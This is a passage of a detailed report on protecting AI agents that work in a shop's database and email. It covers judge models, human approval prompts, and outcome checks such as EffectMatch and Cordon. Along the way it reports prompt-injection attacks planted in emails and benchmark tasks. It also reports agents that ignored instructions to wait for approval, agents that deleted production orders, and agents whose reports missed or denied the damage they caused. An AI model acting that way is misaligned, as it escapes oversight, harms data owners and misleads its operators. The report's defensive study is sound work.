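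| Test | Harm without the judge | Harm with it | Harmless tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (office tasks with planted instructions) | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn (longer tasks of the same kind) | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests from the user) | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9% | 52.8% |

For the first two tests, harm is the share of attacks that succeeded. For AgentHarm, it is a score for how much of a harmful task the agent carried out. The protection did not measurably reduce the number of harmless tasks the agent finished on AgentDojo, but it reduced that number greatly on AgentHarm. The web shop's situation is closer to the first two tests, because its employees are mostly honest but some of the people who email it are not. The judge took 0.6 seconds per call, which added about 2.5 seconds to an AgentDojo task.

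None of these tests covers ordinary accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong orders because a column is empty. Such accidents involve no attacker or harmful request, so a judge trained mainly on attacks may miss them.

### Checks that send a call back for correction

A judge can also look for plain mistakes. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, built 580 test scenarios for agents that handle email, calendars, customer service and similar office work. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 run three checks on every proposed tool call:

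- whether the arguments are complete and make sense in context
- whether the agent has skipped a tool that the task requires
- whether the call is redundant or irrelevant

If any check fails, the agent gets a list of the problems and can revise its plan up to twice. If the plan still fails, the program blocks the call and alerts a person, giving them the full history. In a shop, the second check could catch an agent that cancels an order before finding out whether it can still be cancelled.

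With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent and no checks, 429 scenarios passed and 151 failed. Adding the checks turned 30 of the failures into passes and 2 of the passes into failures, which raised the pass rate from 74.0% to 78.8%.

Some of the 30 might have passed on a second attempt without the checks, because agents' results vary between runs. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, one model's result changed on 94 of 401 tasks between two almost identical runs. But chance would also have turned more than 2 of the passes into failures, so the checks probably caused most of the improvement.

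Naik and colleagues describe the 2 broken scenarios as a false positive rate of 0.5%. This rate measures how often the checks broke a scenario, not how often they flagged a safe call. If an agent revised a safe call that was sent back and still finished the task, the scenario would count as a pass. The low rate suggests that the checks rarely stopped agents from finishing their tasks, but it isn't comparable to StepGuard's 21.6%.

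They also compared the checks with safety instructions in the agent's system prompt, the standing text at the start of its input. The table shows the change in each agent's score, in percentage points.

| Agent's model | Safety instructions | Checks on each call |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |

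Instructions barely helped the three stronger models, possibly because these models already do most of what the instructions require. A check can still help them because it is applied to the particular call and identifies the missing step.

Most failures in this benchmark were not dangerous. The largest group for Opus 4.5 was missing steps, such as creating a meeting without checking for conflicts, so the results are better evidence about reliability than about preventing deletions. Seven of the eight people who wrote the study work for Vectara, which sells a platform for agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write the scenarios, ran the checks and scored the results, and a model may give higher scores to work that satisfies its own checks. Its scores agreed with human reviewers' scores in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

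### When the judge reads what an attacker wrote

The history that helps a judge also exposes it to prompt injection. If a customer's email contains hidden instructions, both the agent and the judge read them, and they may influence the judge's verdict too. Marking the email as untrusted material reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The shop can limit the judge's input to the employee's request and the proposed call. This keeps out the customer's email, but it also keeps out the lookup that shows which Anna Berg the address belongs to. As a compromise, the program can pass on selected facts, such as "this address belongs to a customer", instead of the text they came from. The limits in the database and the mail service should stay in force regardless of the judge's output.

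### Measuring a judge before relying on it

Judges are already in everyday use. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, uses one to check its coding agent's actions before they run. But an error rate measured on code changes would be a poor guide to how well a judge would handle the shop's refunds and customer emails. Performance can vary with the type of action, and Yang's rules did far worse on database actions than on others.

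The shop can run its own test by saving a few hundred real tool calls with their requests, adding dangerous ones based on past mistakes, having two employees label them all, and counting the judge's false alarms and misses separately. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, since the same prompt may then produce different verdicts.

The number of dangerous examples matters most. If the judge catches all 20 of them, it could still miss as many as 14% of dangerous actions, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses less than about 1%, the shop would need 300 dangerous examples with no misses.

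## Human approval before an action runs

When a rule or a judge flags a tool call, the agent program can refuse the call or ask a person. An employee may know things that no guard can look up, for example that the auditor's contract ended in June. That knowledge only helps if the call waits for an answer, the employee can see what the call will do, and the program then runs the same call the employee approved.

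### Who holds the action

In a sound design, the model has no part in the approval. It generates the tool call, and the agent program holds the call and shows it to the employee. The program sends the call to the connector only when the employee presses a button in the program's own window, so the model can't release it by writing "the user has approved this".

Some approval requirements are only instructions to the agent. Yue told OpenClaw not to act until she said so, and SaaStr's project file included an instruction for Replit's agent to make no changes without permission. Both agents acted anyway, because no software held their actions for approval.

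*AskDB* has a more careful procedure, but the agent still decides when to ask. The agent classifies each request as low-risk or high-risk. High-risk requests include any command that changes data, queries on large or sensitive tables, and vague requests such as "clean up old logs". For these, the agent must present a plan with warnings and wait until the user types something like "yes" or "proceed". Before a `TRUNCATE` or `DROP`, it asks for a second confirmation. A high-risk request misclassified as low-risk could run without approval. AskDB already has a separate tool for commands that change data, so its program could hold every call to that tool for approval without relying on the model's judgment.

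The second confirmation adds little if it repeats the first question, because a user who overlooked that the table was in production will probably overlook it again. Making the user type the database's name would at least draw attention to the target. AskDB's tests don't show whether either confirmation prevents mistakes, since a simulated user approved every request with a standard answer.

Prisma stops certain destructive commands until the user consents. This check is ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on the agent remembering an instruction. But the agent relays the consent by running the command again with the user's answer, and the tool can't verify that a person gave that answer.

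### What the person has to see

Recall the agent that was asked to remove abandoned orders on the morning when `paid_at` was still empty in every row. A poor prompt for that deletion looks like this:

```
Allow run_sql?
[Allow]  [Always allow]  [Deny]
```

An employee who sees this learns only that the agent wants to use the database, which is what they asked it to do. A useful prompt for the same call would be:

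```
Delete 52,000 of 52,000 orders?

Database:      PRODUCTION
Also deletes:  130,000 rows in order_items
Your request:  "remove abandoned orders"
To undo:       restore the backup from 2:00 a.m. today
Statement:     DELETE FROM orders WHERE paid_at IS NULL;

[Cancel]  [Delete 52,000 orders]
```

A person who doesn't know SQL can still see that the shop's 52,000 orders can't all be abandoned. The program can get these facts from the database and the hosting company before it asks for approval.

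The model shouldn't write the description that the employee sees before approving an action. If it generates a call that deletes the wrong orders, it might still describe the call as "delete old unpaid orders", and the employee would be relying on that description to catch the mistake. A hidden instruction in a customer's email could also make the description misleading.

For an email, the prompt should show every recipient, the full text, the attachments and any quoted messages. In the salary spreadsheet example, "Anna Berg, customer, outside the company" would reveal the mix-up, while the name alone wouldn't because both women share it. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a dialog that explained the action and offered "Allow" and "Deny", with the exact email under "Details". The reviewer clicked "Details" and read the email, but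 someone approving their twentieth email of the day may not, so it's better to show the recipients and text without requiring a click.

The program then has to run the call it displayed. If it instead has the model generate the statement again after the approval, the database receives a statement the employee hasn't approved.

### How much one approval covers

An approval can cover a single call or a great many:

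| Scope | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Delete these 300 orders | So many prompts that people stop reading them |
| One session or task | Use the mailbox until this task is done | The agent later reads a planted instruction and still has permission |
| One type of action | Always allow changes of order status | The permission covers every future call, including one for the wrong order |
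| Calls below a threshold | Ask only above 100 rows or €200 | The agent makes a large change in many small steps |

A permanent approval for a type of action is reasonable for a narrow tool such as `update_order_status`, but for `execute_sql` it covers every statement that the database account may run. An approval threshold needs to apply to a running total across calls, because an agent that deletes 99 rows at a time never reaches a per-call limit of 100.

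People often approve far more than the single action they are asked about. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python to run, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts.

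### Approval settings in current assistants

Claude became able to send Gmail messages in August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (19 August 2026). By default, Claude needed the user's approval before sending each message, but users could turn this requirement off if their organization allowed it, according to Digital Trends' *Claude can now reply to and send Gmail messages on your behalf*. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor classed the new option as a hazard, with no reports of actual harm.

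Anthropic soon weakened this default. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most approvals, would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. On 29 October, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* still said that Claude would ask for approval before sending, replying to or forwarding an email, unless the user or organization had changed the setting. By 27 November, Anthropic had limited that statement to sessions outside auto mode. In auto mode, Claude can send an email without asking unless the check flags it or the organization requires approval, and Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions".

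A user who wants to approve every email therefore has to choose manual mode, or set the sending tool to "Always ask" where that option exists. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can set each connector tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and members can't override the choice, according to Anthropic's guide to connectors. For the shop, the safest arrangement would be to leave searching on "Always allow" and set sending and forwarding to "Needs approval".

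Owners should check these settings in the product itself. On 1 December, another Anthropic page still described the Gmail connector as read-only, and an owner who relied on that page would see no reason to restrict sending.

ChatGPT groups actions by risk. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

- "Always ask", which covers reading as well as changes
- "Allow read actions", which asks before changes
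- "Allow low-risk actions", which applies if nobody has chosen anything else
- "Allow all actions", which OpenAI labels as an elevated risk

OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need additional review. Under the default setting, ChatGPT may ask the user before sending an email or refuse to send it, but it won't necessarily ask every time. A user with a personal account can sometimes answer a prompt with "Always allow", but OpenAI doesn't offer this as a lasting permission to members of a managed workspace.

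Administrators can turn off an app's write actions and set a default permission for the whole workspace. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, the standard workspace setting leaves out "Allow all actions", though an individual app may still offer it. Apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, but new apps on Enterprise plans are generally off until an administrator enables them. In July 2026 the permission choices still had other names, and one of them, "Important actions", required approval only for actions that would have a meaningful outside effect, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo, according to OpenAI.

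Agents that a company builds in ChatGPT for its own staff have separate settings from ordinary conversations, so reviewing the conversation settings doesn't cover them. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that write data require human approval by default, but the agent's author can change this.

Google's Gemini app is more limited. In August 2026, Google listed finding and summarising Gmail messages among its functions, but not sending them. For work accounts, an administrator must first enable the connection, and can do so for selected departments or groups. Gemini Enterprise, a separate business product, has an action for sending email. In the forum post *Gmail Send Email action unavailable despite correct setup*, a customer reports being unable to send anything after enabling the action for both the data source and the individual user.

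### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because if only 1% of calls are dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

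A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and approving the prompt did no damage.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
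|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either of them | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's count of six cases in which only the testers stopped the command. A person who clicks through every prompt would therefore have added almost nothing to the automated check. The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

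Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it justifies making its own automated check the default. The testers also had little at stake, since the code wasn't theirs and no customer would have lost any data. An employee of the shop might pay more attention to a command that deletes the shop's own orders. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so a company shouldn't assume its own staff would do well without testing them.

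Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the controlled study because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

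### The arithmetic of asking

Suppose the shop's agents make 1,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A guard with a false positive rate of 9%, the rate Yang measured for rules combined with a judge, flags about 89 of the 990 safe calls. If it catches all 10 dangerous calls, an employee gets about 99 prompts a day, and about nine out of ten are false alarms. For half the prompts to be about dangerous calls, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1%.

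The next table compares three policies, assuming an employee needs 30 seconds to read a prompt properly. The figures in the last row are invented for illustration.

| When the program asks | Prompts a day | Dangerous calls among them | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every call | 1,000 | 10 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| When the guard flags a call | 99 | 10 | 50 minutes |
| Only before large or unusual irreversible actions | 20 | 8 | 10 minutes |

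Nobody will spend a whole working day reading prompts, so under the first policy people approve without reading. The second policy seems manageable, but an employee who gets all 99 prompts in one session answers nearly half of them after the fiftieth. If they stop dangerous calls at the testers' average rate of 13.6%, they stop one or two of the day's 10 and the rest run. At the rate for long sessions, about 5%, they stop one every two days.

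Asking less often doesn't solve the problem by itself. With 20 prompts and the testers' early rate of 17%, the employee would still stop only one or two of the eight dangerous calls. The employee would probably give a rare prompt with a row count and a clear target far more attention than the testers gave one command among dozens. Anthropic's study can't confirm this, because it compared people with an automated check, not one kind of prompt with another.

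A company can test whether employees check requests before approving them by occasionally inserting a harmless fake approval request for an obviously wrong action. If most employees approve it, the company learns that its approval step isn't working before anyone approves a real deletion by mistake.

### Does approval only shift the blame?

One objection to approval prompts is that they protect the maker of the agent more than the data. If an employee presses "Allow" and the agent deletes the `orders` table, the maker can say that a human approved the deletion. The objection is fair for a prompt like "Allow run_sql?", because the employee couldn't recognise the danger from it, and pressing "Deny" every time would have made the agent useless.

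Grigorev's case supports the objection, because he let `terraform destroy` run without seeing that the state file now listed the production systems.

Digital Trends notes that turning off approval for Claude's emails puts more responsibility on users and administrators. Someone who turned approval off months ago would then be responsible for an email they never saw.

The better response is to ask for approval rarely, and for actions that nobody can undo. Some products already do this for particular actions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always asks before it permanently deletes files, according to Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*. In ChatGPT, each financial transaction needs its own confirmation even if the user has saved a general permission for the app, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. Anthropic recommends auto mode for most work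 but advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Requiring approval for every irreversible action is too broad a rule for email, because no sent message can be undone. A support agent that answers 300 customers a day would ask for approval 300 times. The shop could let the agent send routine shipping notices to the address in the order, and require approval only when a message has an attachment, promises money or goes to many people. For reversible actions, a log and an easy way to undo them are more useful than a prompt. If an action should never be approved, as may be true of deleting a backup, the program can refuse it without asking an employee.

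Approval requests also have to go to someone who can judge the action. The employee who asked for a €4,000 refund may not have the authority to approve it, and a support worker may not know what is in a column the agent is about to drop. Sending such requests to a second person takes longer, but the delay is easier to accept for a few actions a day than for 99.

### What approval cannot catch

Even an attentive employee can judge only what the approval prompt displays. A prompt to delete Café Linden's customer record might correctly list the record, the orders and their items, but omit the trigger that queues a cancellation email for each order. An employee who approved the deletion would unknowingly approve 1,200 emails.

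The data can also change while the prompt is waiting. ChatGPT can start a task when a new email arrives, and if an action in that task needs approval, OpenAI pauses the task until the user reviews it, which may be the next morning. Suppose an agent proposes at 6 p.m. to run a statement that deletes all orders with no payment date, and the prompt correctly shows 300 orders. Overnight, 12 business customers place orders that they will pay for by invoice, so these have no payment date yet. When an employee approves the deletion of 300 orders at 9 a.m., the statement deletes 312.

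An approval that expires after ten minutes makes this less likely, but overnight requests then need a fresh prompt before anyone can approve them in the morning. The program can also count the rows again just before it runs the statement, and ask again if the number has changed. This catches the increase to 312, but misses changes that leave the count the same. If 12 of the old orders were paid during the night while the 12 new ones came in, the count is still 300, and the deletion removes 12 orders that the employee never saw.

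## Checking the outcome before it becomes final

An outcome check can catch the 12 unseen orders in the overnight deletion because it compares the actual changes with the approved ones while the database can still discard the deletion. The comparison doesn't depend on how the command is worded.

The check has to use the database's own record of what changed, because the agent's account may be wrong. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, agents wrote 616 reports after causing damage, and in at least 26 of them the agent missed or denied the change. Checking whether the task succeeded isn't enough either. One task was to repair a nightly report that failed because five orders had negative totals. In 19 of 612 trials the agent deleted production orders, after which the nightly report might well run.

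### Four ways to check one UPDATE

Suppose a delivery van breaks down with 12 of the shop's orders on board. An employee asks the agent to mark them as delayed, and the agent writes:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'delayed'
WHERE carrier = 'Nordpost';
```

The agent has left out the date, and Nordpost has carried 48,000 of the shop's 52,000 orders. A text rule like the one in *Soteria*, which requires every `UPDATE` to contain `WHERE`, would allow this statement.

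**A dry run** reports what an action would change without changing it. Here the connector can turn the update into a query with the same condition:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE carrier = 'Nordpost';
```

The dry run returns 48,000, so the connector stops. A dry run uses few resources, but it doesn't run triggers, so it misses anything they would write. The data can also change between the dry run and the real one. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this gap on PostgreSQL with scripted agent actions in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. When they forced another program's change in between the check and the write, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. Such collisions are much rarer when they aren't deliberately timed.

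**Counting inside a transaction** removes the gap, because the count comes from the change itself:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'delayed'
WHERE carrier = 'Nordpost';
-- the database reports: UPDATE 48000
ROLLBACK;
```

This works for `UPDATE` and `DELETE` on all the common engines, but not for `DROP` on MySQL or MariaDB. No other program can change those 48,000 orders until the transaction ends, so the connector has to commit or roll back within seconds. If an employee needs time to review the change, the connector can show them a dry run first, then count the affected rows again in the transaction once they have approved.

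**A row limit** makes the rollback automatic. In PostgreSQL the connector can wrap the agent's statement like this:

```sql
DO $$
DECLARE n integer;
BEGIN
  UPDATE orders SET status = 'delayed'
  WHERE carrier = 'Nordpost';
  GET DIAGNOSTICS n = ROW_COUNT;
  IF n <> 12 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'expected 12 rows, found %', n;
  END IF;
END $$;
```

The error cancels the update. The number 12 has to come from the employee or the shop's records, because an agent that counted the matching rows itself would enter 48,000.

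Requiring exactly 12 rows, rather than at most 12, also catches a statement that changes nothing. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) gave two models six rules for a university's database, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor, and asked them to write SQL that adds or changes a record. In 40 of 60 trials, the SQL silently skipped any write that would break a rule. An agent program that doesn't read the row count would treat the skipped write as done.

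Kalumin and Deshpande want to store such rules in the database as constraints, which the engine tests on the resulting data, whoever wrote the statement. Most engines support only simple constraints, such as requiring each email address in a table to be unique. A constraint could stop any agent from storing a negative price, but it wouldn't help with the van, because "delayed" is a valid status for any order and no permanent rule can specify in advance how many orders will be late on a given day.

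As in the overnight deletion, the count can match even when the orders are wrong, for example the 12 on yesterday's van. The employee can avoid this by approving the 12 order numbers, which the connector then puts into the statement. In *Look Before You Leap*, a study of edits to program code, Althoubi (2026) shifted files by one line after each edit was written but before it was applied. Edits addressed by line number then corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error, which Althoubi calls a silent failure. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced were never applied in the wrong place, and stopped with an error if there was no match. Like the quoted text, an order number is safer because it still refers to the same order after other rows have been added or removed.

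**A database branch** is a copy that shares the original's stored data and saves only the differences, so the hosting company doesn't have to duplicate a large database. *BranchBench* (2026) describes how the hosting companies Neon and Xata do this for PostgreSQL. The agent runs its update on the branch, so the live shop doesn't change. The employee finds 48,000 delayed orders on the branch, and the connector deletes it.

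Branches suit agents because agents try things out more than people do. At Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). Of the older alternatives, copying the whole database takes more resources as it grows, and copying some rows into a scratch table doesn't cover schema changes, according to *Zeta-Lite* (2026). Many of the branching systems examined in *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) took seconds or minutes to create a branch, which is fine for one update but too slow for an agent that tries hundreds of variants.

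Customers keep ordering while the employee inspects the branch, so replacing the live database with the branch would lose those orders. Instead, the agent has to run the approved statement again on the live data, and the connector still has to check the result there.

| Method | What happens to the 48,000 orders | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Nothing, and the connector learns the count | Triggers, and changes made before the real run |
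| Count in a transaction | They change provisionally, then change back | Rows written in other tables |
| Row limit | The same, without anyone having to look | Twelve wrong orders |
| Branch | They change only in the copy | Differences between the copy and the live data |

None of these methods reliably catches an unexpected write to another table. A branch contains whatever the triggers wrote, but an employee who looks only at `orders` won't see it.

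### EffectMatch and invoice 4711

EffectMatch, which Zhang and colleagues presented in September 2026, checks the full set of changes instead of a count. In their invoice example, the application approves one change, and a trigger adds a second:

```
A = { invoice 4711: status pending → paid }

E = { invoice 4711: status pending → paid,
      new notification for invoice 4711 }
```

*A* is the approved outcome and *E* is the observed one. Both are lists of changes in which repetitions count, so inserting the same notification twice is different from inserting it once. EffectMatch handles the invoice as follows:

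1. The application writes down *A* before anything runs. The agent proposes the SQL.
2. EffectMatch examines the agent's database account and the current configuration. If the account could make lasting changes by a route that EffectMatch neither observes nor blocks, it refuses to start.
3. It runs the agent's SQL in a transaction and holds the transaction open.
4. Logging triggers on every registered table record each write, whether it came from the agent's statement or from another trigger. EffectMatch also makes the database run any triggers that would normally wait until the commit.
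5. It compares this record with *A*.
6. Because *E* contains an extra notification, EffectMatch rolls back both changes. The invoice stays pending, and the notifications table stays empty.
7. It saves the decision. Other programs read it before they start work that depends on the payment, such as reconciling the accounts.

The comparison has three possible results:

| Result | Meaning | Consequence for an open transaction |
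|---|---|---|
| Exact | *E* is complete and equals *A* | EffectMatch commits, after a last check |
| Diverged | *E* is complete and differs from *A* | Rollback |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch can't establish that *E* is complete | Rollback |

"Complete" means the record covers every change the action made within the registered tables and routes. Otherwise, a missing log entry could make a wrong result look right. In one test, Zhang and colleagues left the extra write out of *E*, and the system committed that write in all 20 runs.

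The level of detail in *A* and *E* is chosen beforehand. The simplest version lists the type of write, the table and the number of writes. Two imports of 200 customers would then look identical even if one contained a misspelled name, so the database experiments also compared the stored values.

### An approval that works once

An approval can become outdated before the update runs. Suppose the company blocks the vendor after someone has approved payment of invoice 4711. The update would still make exactly the approved change, but the company no longer wants it. EffectMatch therefore ties each approval to its source, the current state of the task and one particular execution. It marks the approval as used before the first write, so if the program crashes after that, a retry needs a new approval. This prevents a lost response from leading to a second payment.

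It is hard to decide how strictly to tie an approval to the current state. If an accountant adds a note to an invoice, the record changes but the approved payment is still fine. In the PostgreSQL tests in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, a guard that stopped whenever the record's version number had changed blocked 80% of the writes for which the intervening change was harmless. A guard that rechecked the safety conditions themselves, such as whether a snapshot was still validated, blocked none of these writes. Neither guard allowed an unsafe write in the main tests, but the second missed all five additional hazards that its conditions didn't cover.

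The agent program should also keep the version number itself. When the guard used the number that the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of the decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models often wrote a different number from the one they had been shown, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

### How EffectMatch did in tests

The most direct comparison with a text-based guard used three public database tasks: importing customers, reorganizing employee records, and compiling sales and music charts. Zhang and colleagues used AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier, to write a rule that checked which tables the SQL wrote to and how. They ran each case three times.

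| Case | Runs | AgentSpec rule rejected | EffectMatch rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unapproved write visible in the SQL | 9 | 9 | Not part of this comparison |
| Extra write by a trigger | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Row missing because of a trigger | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Value altered by a trigger | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the last three rows, the agent's SQL was the same as in the correct runs, so the AgentSpec rule could not detect any of the 27, and neither could any other rule that checks the same text. The test's design guaranteed this result. The test confirms that EffectMatch catches these changes, but it can't show how often triggers cause such problems in practice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check inside the transaction would reject the extra write if the check had the same approved result and complete record.

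A second set of tests used simulated work in shopping, customer support and travel. For twelve tasks, Zhang and colleagues worked out the correct result from the customer's request and the business rules before running anything. In one task, a customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled in an order. The phone has arrived, but its case hasn't shipped, so the correct result is to cancel the case and refund 35. When the researchers raised the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result. It rejected all 117 wrong results in this group.

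The largest comparison covered 206 tasks, each run three times. Besides the normal runs, Zhang and colleagues tested a variant with one write left out and another with one write repeated. They compared EffectMatch with running the calls directly and with a common safeguard that discards everything if any tool reports an error.

| Outcome, out of 618 runs | Direct | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
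|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run ends in the correct state | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong result saved after a missing write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong result saved after a repeated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Discarding on error did nothing to stop harmful repetitions, because a repeated call usually succeeds. It also threw out the results of 21 normal runs in which the agent hit an error and recovered. EffectMatch ignores how the agent reached the final data, so there were no grounds for it to reject the 480 repeated-write runs in which the repetition left that data unchanged.

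Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the comparison, it saved all 27 wrong database results and all 117 wrong results from the twelve tasks. Other removals had equally uniform effects over 20 runs each:

- If an approval could be used twice, a replay caused a duplicate effect every time.
- Without the saved decision, a dependent action ran after a result had already been found wrong.
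- If the final permit wasn't tied to the result that had passed the check, a test that swapped a "paid" invoice for a "cancelled" one succeeded.

Each fault was designed to exploit the missing part, so the perfect scores aren't surprising. They still show that comparing results is only one of several things the system has to do correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the check would interfere with the work of live agents. Three agent set-ups, two using a DeepSeek model and one using OpenAI's Codex, did six tasks three times each, with and without EffectMatch. All 108 runs produced the correct result, and EffectMatch saved the changes in 51 of the 54 runs that used it. In the other three, the agent never called the tool that marks a task as finished, so its changes stayed in a private copy. The team then made the program trigger the check itself when the agent stops normally,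 and three reruns succeeded. No agent made a mistake in these runs, so they don't show whether EffectMatch would catch one.

The check is fast, adding a median of about 1 millisecond on 18 of the simulated tasks. For a small PostgreSQL operation with five changes, examining the configuration raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds, still far less than the 0.6 seconds StepGuard's judge takes per call. Locks may slow a busy shop more than the check itself does. EffectMatch locks all registered tables (11 to 13 in the three database tasks) from before it reads the initial data until the transaction ends. During that time, customers presumably can't place orders that write to those tables, so a slow statement would hold up orders across the website.

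### Someone has to write down the approved outcome

Zhang and colleagues created the faults themselves, and they chose the twelve tasks because the requests were clear enough to have one correct result. For the 206 tasks, *A* came from a saved successful run. This is a fair test of whether the system enforces a given target, but a company using the agent usually wouldn't have the correct result in advance.

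The database version also covers few kinds of task so far. Zhang and colleagues started from 21 public database tasks and implemented three. Ten of the others needed support the system didn't have, such as preparation steps or a specification of the business rules. Five required new functions, triggers or permissions, which are common work for an agent that maintains a database.

Even among the three tasks that Zhang and colleagues implemented, one had contradictory instructions. The detailed instructions for the employee records were to add two people and delete one, which leaves nine, but the closing sentence gives the total as ten. Zhang and colleagues followed the detailed instructions. A company's own requests will contain similar contradictions, and someone has to resolve them before an exact comparison is possible.

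For the web shop, the effort depends on the request:

| Request | What *A* would contain | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark order 42 as shipped | One status change, and the notice that the trigger queues | Code written once for all orders |
| Mark the van's 12 orders as delayed | Twelve status changes, listed by order number | The delivery company's list |
| Remove abandoned orders | Every order to delete, with its items | An employee who reviews the list |
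| Tidy up the database | Nobody can say in advance | Nobody |

The first row also shows how an outcome check can raise false alarms. If the developer forgets to include the notice, EffectMatch will reject every shipment, even though the shop wants the email. This is annoying but useful, because the first rejection reveals the forgotten trigger, which the developer can then approve or remove.

The agent must not supply the approved outcome, *A*, itself. If it misreads the request and enters order 24, an *A* derived from its own call will also contain order 24, and the comparison will show an exact match. The comparison will also show a match if the employee types the wrong number. An outcome check guarantees that the database contains what someone approved, so its value depends on how carefully they approved it.

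### Why email resists an outcome check

A database can hold a finished change and then discard it, but most outside services can't. Zhang and colleagues sort outside services by how much control remains. Some can stage a change, preparing it completely and making it final later. Others can't stage changes, but the company can force every request through a gateway that holds the only credential. With the rest, a program can only inspect the result afterwards.

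Email can fall into any of these groups, depending on how the shop sends it:

| Kind of service | Email equivalent | What the check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Can stage a change | A locked draft, or a message waiting in a delay queue | Compare the recipients, text and attachments with the approval, and delete the message if they differ |
| Exclusive gateway | `notify_customer`, if the agent has no other way to send | Build the message from the approval, so the agent can't add a recipient |
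| Inspection afterwards | `send_email` with immediate delivery | Read the Sent folder, stop further steps and alert someone |

An email draft is the closest equivalent to an open database transaction, provided the agent can't send it or change it after the check. Delayed sending works the same way until the delay runs out, so an automatic comparison suits it better than human review.

The gateway prevents errors in the request rather than detecting them in the result. It takes the address and wording from what someone approved and attaches a key that blocks duplicates. However, anything it sends is final. If the reply gets lost, EffectMatch records the result as indeterminate and doesn't automatically resend the request.

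Inspecting the result of an action afterwards can still block the agent's next step. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GitHub, a website for software projects, with a program that read an issue back after an agent had changed it. When the test separately altered the issue's title, the program detected the change in all 40 runs and blocked the next step, but the wrong title remained. Similarly, a program that finds the salary spreadsheet in an email account's Sent folder can stop the agent from sending a second one.

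To check a staged message, software needs an approved outcome, *A*, to compare it with. A shipping notice has fixed wording, so the connector can check it character by character. If the agent writes a new answer to each customer, nobody knows the correct text in advance, so a person has to define *A* by reading and approving each message. A draft also doesn't list the people behind a group address such as `everyone@`.

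A company can still benefit from holding messages until the agent has finished. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's file changes in a private copy and its outgoing messages in an "outbox", then checks them all together at the end. In the paper's example, an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Because Cordon records which results went into the summary, it can connect the message to the log even if the wording has changed. It also cancels a task whose deletions exceed a limit, much like the row limit above.

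In a test by Chen and colleagues, Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks before any harm became final, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. They designed the tasks around the kind of risk that Cordon addresses, so the difference would probably be smaller on other tasks. They also note that nothing can retract a message once Cordon has released it.

An outbox also lets the shop commit a database change before sending the email about it. When the agent marks order 42 as shipped and writes to the customer, the connector can hold the email until the database has committed the change. If the outcome check rejects the update, the connector deletes the email, so the customer isn't told about a shipment that didn't happen. If the email fails after the commit, the customer gets the news late, which an employee can easily fix.
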